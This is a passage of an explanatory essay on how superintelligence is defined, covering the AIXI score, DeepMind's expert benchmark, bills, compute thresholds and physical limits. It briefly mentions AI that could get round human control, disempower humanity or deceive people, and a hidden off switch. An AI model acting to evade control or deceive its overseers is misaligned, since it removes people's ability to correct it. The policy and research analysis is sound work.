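The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before the score existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. In the toy case, it would start with probabilities of about 80% for alternation, 20% for the slide and 0.2% for chess. A reward of 1/32 in the first round would rule out everything but the slide, because no other environment gives that reward. After each observation, AIXI updates its probabilities, works through every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

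No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each further gain.

AIXI is still far from omnipotent. It can predict a fair coin no better than anyone else, and intelligence can even be a disadvantage when information is missing. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots anyone who says it. An intelligent player will have learned the pattern by then and will die, while a player not intelligent enough to notice it might survive.

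Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence and extrapolate from current systems to approach it from below. They acknowledge that a real ASI may look nothing like the extrapolation. The upper bound is exact for a coin game, whose rules fit on a page, but nobody can write down the rules of an economy or an immune system. Genewein and colleagues also list physical and computational limits, but concede that these do not easily show whether an ASI could do something specific, such as cure ageing.

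### Ten thousand experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues also give a more tangible standard. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and would do it perhaps ten times faster.

Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, or 2,500 careers of 40 years each. With 50,000 experts, the total is 500,000 person-years. The machine would have about one year to do better. Person-years are only a rough guide to this standard. Ten thousand chess masters, for example, do not play much better than one, and the definition compares the machine with the best result the group could achieve by any method, including leaving the work to its most gifted member.

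This standard gives a policy analyst some help. If an analyst asks what 10,000 skilled hackers could do to a power grid with ten years to prepare, the engineers who defend power grids could give at least part of an answer. Nobody can answer the same question about an actor that can do anything. But the standard, like Good's definition, sets only a minimum. An analyst should expect a safeguard that would fail against the 10,000 hackers to fail against an ASI, but one that would hold against them might still fail against a system far above the minimum.

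Google DeepMind's definition fixes the starting year at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed year, humans could in principle match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Google DeepMind judges that ten years from 2010 would not be enough to build an ASI, and what AI researchers had built by 2020 gives no reason to disagree.

Fixing the year has a drawback not discussed in the paper. Where later tools have transformed a task, the 2010 experts are a weak standard, and a machine could beat them without being better than today's experts. People defending a hospital's computers in 2030 will want to know whether a system can beat them when they are using the software of 2030, which will probably include AI.

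The alternative "human obsolescence" definition avoids this problem by counting a system as an ASI if it does as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition partly because it is harder to meet, possibly much harder, if people working with AI can still contribute long after AI has overtaken them. They also objected that it wrongly suggests people would have no role left, when somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

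The objections are reasonable, but the rejected definition has a practical advantage. An evaluator could run the same system with and without human help and compare the results. If help from even a few people improves the results, the system is not superintelligent under this definition. The definition is also more directly relevant to oversight, because it depends on whether people can still contribute anything.

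### How could anyone test it?

The 2010 standard cannot be tested directly. The experts would have to work without anything they had learned since 2010. Even the smallest version of the human side of the test would take ten years and cost $20 billion for one problem, at $200,000 per person-year.

A comparison with past research would be cheaper. Evaluators could choose a problem that was open in 2010, see how much progress a large research field had made on it by 2020, and give the machine a year to do better. But if the system was trained on recent text, its training data will include the answers. A developer could train a new system only on text from before 2011, but the test would then measure that system instead of the original one.

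Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the leak on a much smaller scale. They gave AI agents the central questions of research papers that were not yet public, so the answers were not on the web, and then asked each paper's authors to grade the results. But each paper had taken a handful of people some months, and grading work of even that size took experts days.

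On some tasks, nobody could tell whether the machine or the human experts had done better. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that researchers never observe the outcome of a treatment or policy that nobody chose. If a machine advises a government to raise interest rates and the experts advise it to cut them, the government can do only one. Other tasks, such as finding out whether a drug still works after ten years, cannot be done ten times faster by anyone.

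Legg and Hutter said that their score was a definition, not a practical test. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence, which mathematicians find useful although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) still described building a practical test from the score as "not straightforward".

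Logic does not rule out all testing. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) examined the theorem behind other researchers' arguments that no general procedure could decide whether an arbitrary machine is safely contained. Fox found that the theorem does not apply to every trait, so deciding whether a machine is intelligent is not necessarily impossible. In any case, evaluators need to judge one particular machine and can usually settle for good evidence.

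It is much easier to show that a system is not superintelligent than to show that it is. Any small team is part of the larger group, so a machine that loses to five people with tools from 2010 has also failed against 10,000. A few clear losses on important tasks would be enough to show that a system doesn't qualify.

### The choice of reference machine

The score depends on which reference machine is chosen. Legg and Hutter thought the choice hardly mattered, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter program. Switching machines therefore changes every complexity by at most the length of the interpreter.

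That is reassuring for some purposes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor using the same simplicity weighting will make only a fixed number of extra mistakes if its designer picks a different machine. But complexity is an exponent in the score, so 11 extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 2,000, and 100 bits by a factor of about 10³⁰.

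In the toy case, suppose a different reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit, alternation 12 bits and the slide 14 bits. The chess specialist now scores 0.5 and the planner about 0.0001, so their order has reversed even though neither of them has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score close to the minimum if its designer uses one reference machine and its examiner uses another.

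Their proof uses a "dogmatic prior". They choose the reference machine so that AIXI initially assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a certain routine. AIXI therefore follows the routine as long as it yields even a little reward, and gets no evidence that departing would be safe. If the routine is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and the others incorrectly, AIXI will do so, and its predictions will be less accurate than coin tosses.

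Such machines are obviously contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory way to define a sensible one. One earlier attempt failed mathematically. Another approach requires a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Hutter co-wrote the score, this critique and *From AGI to ASI*, which grants that the choice of machine may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice and says that it does not use the score literally. That defends the 2010 standard against the critique, since the standard doesn't mention reference machines. It is a weaker defense of the paper's decision to leave AGI and ASI loosely defined, which the paper justifies by describing a continuum with a large gap between the two. Leike and Hutter's result means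 that the size of the gap, and even which of two systems is ahead, can depend on the machine.

### Whose tasks count?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the score would still favour simple environments. The economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but they object to this weighting because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones.

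*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving software would get the passenger home, but it would do badly in almost every other environment. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as the driving software. A specialised system may still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set grows broader.

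That is true of the average, but policymakers seldom care about it. Suppose the toy table had breaking into bank computers in place of chess. A system that could break into any bank in the world would add 0.0002 to its score through that ability, and a regulator who looked only at the score would rank the system last. The paper acknowledges that the tasks could be restricted to those of current and future human interest, but many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees would then be lost. The paper's own definition of ASI already has that restriction, though it does not list the tasks.

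### Uneven ability

Current AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder to people. Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which AI agents beat human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success. In one, agents searched for ways to train a small language model faster, and an automatic check scored each attempt.

AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data has drifted from what a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The original authors rejected both resulting papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

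Both agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The agent working on data drift tried a few signals from inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers found many of the same faults during the work, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

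The same unevenness appears within the study. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who were asked about this beforehand and answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers in mind, but the scores were too low for a little bias to explain.

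These rejections do not show that the agents fall short of AGI, because the median person could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper either. They also do not strictly show that the agents fail the ASI standard, because experts in 2010 had no large language models to study. The two reviews are more informative than either label about whether AI can take over AI research.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that ability may be "jagged" and that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Their definition of ASI requires superiority at virtually all tasks, so a system won't qualify until its slowest-developing abilities have caught up. It could be far better than any group of experts at breaking into computers years before that. A government that waited for ASI before acting would act too late to deal with the abilities that arrived first.

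One remedy is to make the categories finer. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to classing systems as either narrow or general, as the levels of AGI do, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Another remedy is to drop the single grade, which would also suit those who doubt that intelligence is a single scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels, sets out a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, so that evaluators can measure them separately. An analyst could then look up the ability that a particular policy depends on, but would still have to decide how much of that ability is dangerous.

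## Superintelligence defined in petitions, bills and agreements

Researchers can leave the threshold for superintelligence vague because crossing it has no legal consequences. Once a government bans or licenses superintelligence, a developer has to know whether the rule covers the system it plans to build, and a regulator has to know in time to stop it. The timing is difficult because, if the people who want a ban are right about the danger, it will be too late to act once an illegal system has been built.

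Drafters have tried to define superintelligence by comparing a system with humans, listing what it can do, or measuring what goes into making it. These methods are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical model. Suppose a planned model will be better than any person at mathematics and software but will often lose track of projects that last more than a few days, an exaggerated version of the uneven ability that Kirgis and colleagues found. It will have 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and will learn from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Before training, the developer knows only the parameter and token counts.

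### Better than all humans

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. The accompanying context refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call for a prohibition does not itself define superintelligence.

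"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues report in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that some experts use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses the brightest minds, while others mean AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. Google DeepMind's standard, tens of thousands of coordinated experts, falls between the two.

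The invented model is not superintelligent on any of these readings, because it fails at long projects. But its developer could not have been sure of that before training. A developer could also easily avoid a ban with this wording. The ban would cover only systems that excel at "essentially all" tasks, so the developer could leave a system poor at a few important ones, however dangerous it was at the rest.

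The call to prohibit *development* raises another difficulty, because work towards superintelligence looks much like work on any better AI system. The context paragraph mentions companies that have announced superintelligence as their goal, but they could avoid a ban based on stated goals by no longer stating them.

### A list of characteristics

The month before, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

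- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity."

The invented model might well be able to rewrite its own software, but it cannot work reliably for long stretches, so it does not currently qualify. It might qualify if somebody could easily correct the fault, perhaps by adding a program that breaks each project into short tasks and checks the results, but nobody will know how easy that is until somebody tries.

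The bill's definition of superintelligence requires less ability than most researchers' definitions do. It does not specify which humans to compare the system with, and matching people on most tasks is roughly what Google DeepMind calls AGI.

Little depends on this definition, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent and draw up options for that case, including nationalisation. The legal duties fall on developers of "advanced" systems, defined separately as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers would have to hand over code, training data and other material on request. Those who refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

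On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." Their press release for the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains.

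The difference matters because violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. Existing chatbots arguably match ordinary people across a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording could have outlawed products already on sale. It might also have covered the invented model, which the later wording probably does not cover.

Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligent if it has "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity. This criterion comes closest to what the sponsors fear, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could disempower humanity, which experts have argued about for decades and nobody could safely test.

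The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The invented model would probably have the last of these. Evaluators can test for each ability separately, which is an advantage over comparing a system with humanity as a whole. But read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover a program that bluffs at poker.

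### Counting operations

Developers cannot foresee all of a system's abilities, but they can calculate how much arithmetic its training will take. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. The invented model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows which chips the developer used, and for how long, can roughly check the figure.

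The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses this quantity, usually called training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, and must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

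In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply a compute threshold to superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and verify that members comply. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using current, safe AI applications. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

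Compute is only a measurable proxy for capability. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold, and none was superintelligent by any definition researchers use. But an inaccurate proxy can still be useful. Nuclear inspectors class uranium as highly enriched once 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235, although weapons generally use about 90%. The 20% line is easy to measure, and crossing it gives other governments some warning.

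The Sanders-Casar bill has a numerical trigger too. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that its temporary pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The invented model therefore gets quite different treatment from each text:

| Text | Is the invented model superintelligent? | What would the rule do? | Could the developer know before training? |
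|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Nothing | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No, unless its fault is easy to correct | Nothing, because it is below 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Probably not, under the later wording | Pause it, and probably ban it as a precursor | Yes for the pause, no for the ban |
| EU AI Act | The rule does not depend on this | Require notice and risk management | Yes |
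| MIRI draft agreement | The training limit does not depend on this | Forbid it | Yes |

Where a developer can know in advance whether a definition covers a model, the answer depends on the model's size. A less capable model of the same size would be classified the same way, and a model with the same abilities but a hundredth of the training compute would fall below every numerical threshold in the table.

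### How better methods erode a threshold

A model like that may eventually be built, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months.

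If the trend continued, developers could soon reproduce the invented model's abilities without crossing the thresholds:

| Compute needed halves every | Below the EU's 10²⁵ after | Below MIRI's 10²⁴ after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 9 months | 26 months |
| 8 months | 15 months | 41 months |
| 14 months | 26 months | 72 months |

The estimate is the best known of its kind, but it averages over many methods and ends before the release of models that reason at length when answering. Those models improve partly by using more compute after training, which a limit on training compute does not cover. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it some of the large model's ability with less compute.

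At the middle rate, regulators would have to cut a threshold by about 65% a year to keep it at the same level of ability. The European Commission can change its threshold. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. A threshold that keeps falling will also eventually cover university groups and small firms whose models pose no danger.

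To slow the erosion of the numerical limit on training, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is coherent, but it brings back the question that the limit was supposed to avoid. An inspector would have to decide whether a paper on faster training advances toward superintelligence, and almost any improvement in AI does so a little.

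### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

In September 2026, President Donald Trump used "superintelligence" in a much broader sense. He told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI by that name because the word artificial "makes it sound fake," Roll Call reported.

Later that week, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, which the Express Tribune covered in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The two governments can talk under different names because neither has to decide whether a particular system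 is covered, as they would have to do to verify a ban.

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents wherever the law allows. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order for now gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people set, which may include an agency's spam filter.

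The same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is one page long, and detailed press reports mention no definition of superintelligence. It doesn't need one because it is voluntary and has no penalties. But the companies still have to decide which systems to audit and what to test, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

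The executive order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November, 60 days, to propose a legal definition of superintelligence. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and no text seems to have appeared by the start of December. On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the post, in which Trump gave no legal basis for such a rule.

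The new usage has already muddled the argument over a ban, because Trump has used the word for the whole AI industry and Casar for machines that nobody has built. In September, Casar complained that the president wanted to encourage what Casar's bill would ban. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a November post in which Trump declared his full support for "Super Intelligence (SI)" and encouraged states to welcome the technology.

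Landes reports that the Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee after the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar and Hawley-Blumenthal bills would then have to reintroduce them and could change the definitions.

### Should the term stay loose?

The best argument for a loose term is that people can act together without first agreeing on a threshold. The Statement soon had more than 50,000 signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A threshold such as 10²⁵ would have meant little to many of them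 and given some a reason not to sign.

The loose definition also lets people with different fears sign the same statement. Amadori and colleagues distinguish people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others from people who expect humanity to lose control of it. Someone who fears a rival country's dominance and someone who fears extinction can both want nobody to build it yet.

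But people who agree on a loose sentence may not agree on any particular policy. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Others can also cite a loose sentence for purposes its signatories never discussed. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Senator Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement's call in support of a moratorium on building data centres, which the Statement does not mention.

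Loose wording is also well established in law, where legislators often write standards such as "reasonable care" and leave courts to work out what they require, one case at a time. This keeps the law up to date as technology changes, but courts usually learn from harm that has already happened. That would be a poor way to prevent a disaster that nobody survives, though it would be tolerable if dangerous abilities arrived gradually, as Aaronson expects, with clumsy failures first.

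Precision matters most for enforcement. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a defence lawyer could readily challenge a ban on exceeding human performance "across most domains" as too vague. A compute threshold gives clear notice, but developers can stay just below it. A developer who wants to avoid the European presumption can plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and try to improve performance by other means.

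The European rule handles this better than a numerical threshold alone would, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a developer can contest the presumption above it. This means developers of smaller models cannot be completely sure whether their models will be designated. But the Commission can consider benchmark results and the number of users when it makes that decision, and does not have to decide whether the model has surpassed humanity.

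## Physical and computational limits, and how little they rule out

A legal definition settles which systems a rule covers, but not what those systems could do. The laws of physics and mathematics are an obvious place to look for an upper bound on their abilities, because no developer can get around them. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list six kinds of limit it would face.

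| Kind of limit | Something no system could do |
|---|---|
| Physics | Get a reply from a computer 5,000 km away in under 33 milliseconds |
| Real time | Observe this year how a treatment affects people 20 years from now |
| Manipulation of matter | Melt a tonne of steel without supplying the heat |
| Observability | Predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay |
| Complexity | Solve every case of certain search problems quickly, if a widely held conjecture is true |
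| Logic | Tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

### How far computers are from the physical limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

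A data centre of that size with recent Nvidia chips performs something like 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. This can't be compared directly with Landauer's bound, which limits bit erasures rather than operations. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes on the order of a thousand logic gates, most of which erase about a bit each time. By this rough conversion, the data centre erases 10²⁴ bits a second, and Landauer's bound would allow about 350,000 times as much computing from the same power.

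According to Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, computations per joule have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that pace, chips would reach the bound in about 29 years. Progress seems to have slowed since 2000 to a doubling every two and a half years or so, and at that rate reaching the bound would take nearly half a century.

Chip designers will probably run into other obstacles first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. One reason is that an ordinary transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 extra millivolts to raise its current tenfold, so designers cannot keep lowering the voltage to save power. But this limit applies to one kind of device, much as Smalley's argument about fingers did. Landauer's bound is more general, but even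 that minimum is lower in a colder computer and does not apply to a *reversible* computer, which never erases anything.

The other physical limits on the list are even further away. Bremermann's limit on computation speed, for example, allows one kilogram of matter to process about 10⁵⁰ bits a second.

### Matter and time

A large energy requirement does not necessarily rule out a project that rearranges matter. Genewein and colleagues decline to promise a Dyson sphere, a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Some designs would take Mercury apart for material. Lifting all of Mercury's mass out of the planet's own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or three billion years of energy use at the world's present rate. But if the builders started with the world's present energy supply and doubled it every year by using collectors to make more collectors, they would finish in the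 32nd year. The time needed depends on how fast the equipment can copy itself, which brings back the unresolved argument about assemblers.

Waiting is harder to avoid. A drug trial that measures outcomes after ten years can't finish sooner unless a simulation or an early sign can stand in for the outcome. Engineers can simulate an aircraft wing well enough to skip many experiments, but nobody can do that for a whole organism or an economy.

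Early signs can mislead too. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A superintelligence would probably choose its early signs better and could run thousands of experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for some of the results.

### Predicting a pinball

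Limits on observation matter most in *chaotic* systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Pinball is a simple example. Suppose the radii of the ball and a round bumper add up to 5 cm, and the next bumper is 10 cm away. A ball that arrives 1 mm off-centre hits the curved surface at a slight angle and leaves at twice that angle. By the time it reaches the next bumper, it is about 5 mm off:

new error = old error × (1 + 2 × 10/5) = 5 × old error

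Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five. Once the error reaches 2.5 cm, a forecaster can no longer predict the ball's direction.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about the least quantum mechanics allows | 22 |

Measuring 10,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom instead of a thousandth of a millimetre, lets a forecaster predict only six more bounces. Greater intelligence does not help, because the forecaster already knows the laws of motion and lacks only the information.

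But a limit on prediction does not always limit what can be achieved. A good pinball player does not need to predict 12 bounces, because the player can catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim again. Chaos can even help someone who can keep making corrections. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used the sensitivity of orbits near the Earth and Moon to send a spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

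### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. In 1969, he argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than a system like pinball, because it contains eddies of every size and errors grow faster in the smaller ones.

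Suppose an error takes five days to spread through the largest weather systems, and 63% as long each time the eddies halve in size, the ratio given by the standard theory of turbulence. A forecaster who measures successively smaller eddies can then predict 3.15 days further ahead, then another 1.98, then another 1.25. The total, 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + …, never exceeds about 13.5 days, however fine the measurements. Lorenz estimated a limit of a few weeks for the largest weather patterns, and about two weeks became the usual figure for day-to-day weather.

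Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2019 with detailed physical models of the atmosphere. Useful forecasts for the middle latitudes then reached about ten days ahead. The team found that cutting the error in the starting conditions tenfold would extend that range by up to five days, and that a limit would probably remain even with a nearly perfect model.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington later reported longer horizons in two studies using GraphCast, an AI forecasting model from Google DeepMind. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. In their 2024 study of a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the adjusted forecasts were better for about 23 days. In a 2025 study, they did the same for twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020. The adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86%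 on average, and the forecasts retained some skill for more than 30 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because they required knowing the weather they were meant to predict. They might still show that better measurements would allow a month's warning, but some of the adjustments seem to have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the 2020 starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error fell by at most 21%. The gain in the heatwave study had carried over much better.

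Using AI models to locate the limit also has a more basic problem. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable indefinitely. GraphCast may have the same fault. Two weeks may prove too low for large-scale weather patterns, but these studies did not establish a longer limit.

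Of the six kinds of limit, this one is closest to what people already do. A superintelligence could probably extend a ten-day weather forecast by days, but not by years. Meteorologists can establish that because they know the equations of the atmosphere, but nobody has comparable equations for politics. A system that could not forecast a storm three weeks ahead could still design roofs that would survive it.

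### Hard problems with easy cases

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly, though finding one may take far longer.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which works like a puzzle about switches. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and at least one must be in its listed position. The task is to find a setting of all the switches that satisfies every rule. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. A 350,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, which would reach Landauer's bound, would let this search handle only 18 more switches.

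A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

In 1998, researchers proved that predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in a simplified model. The model treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid, and the task is to find the fold that brings the most water-avoiding beads together. This result did not rule out accurate predictions for many real proteins. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the structures in a blind competition about as accurately as laboratory methods, and its developers have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Not all of these are good. In human proteins, AlphaFold's predictions were rated confident for the positions of 58% of the amino acids, although many of the rest probably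 have no fixed shape.

The proofs are correct, but they concern the hardest strings of beads anyone could write down. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably inside a cell, often in less than a second, so the proteins biologists care about are unusually easy cases. AlphaFold also avoids searching through all possible folds, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined and uses related sequences from other species as clues.

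Settling for a good answer instead of the best one often helps too, but Walsh points out that the quality of such shortcuts is also limited. In 3-SAT, setting every switch at random satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better result in every case unless P = NP. But this is another worst-case result, and programs routinely solve industrial versions of the puzzle with millions of switches.

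Hardness matters more when someone deliberately chooses hard cases, as cryptographers do when they generate keys. Aaronson's proposal for a hidden off switch relies on this kind of hardness. It needs a problem that is hard in almost every randomly chosen case, and assuming that such a problem exists is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### The refutation of a conjectured limit

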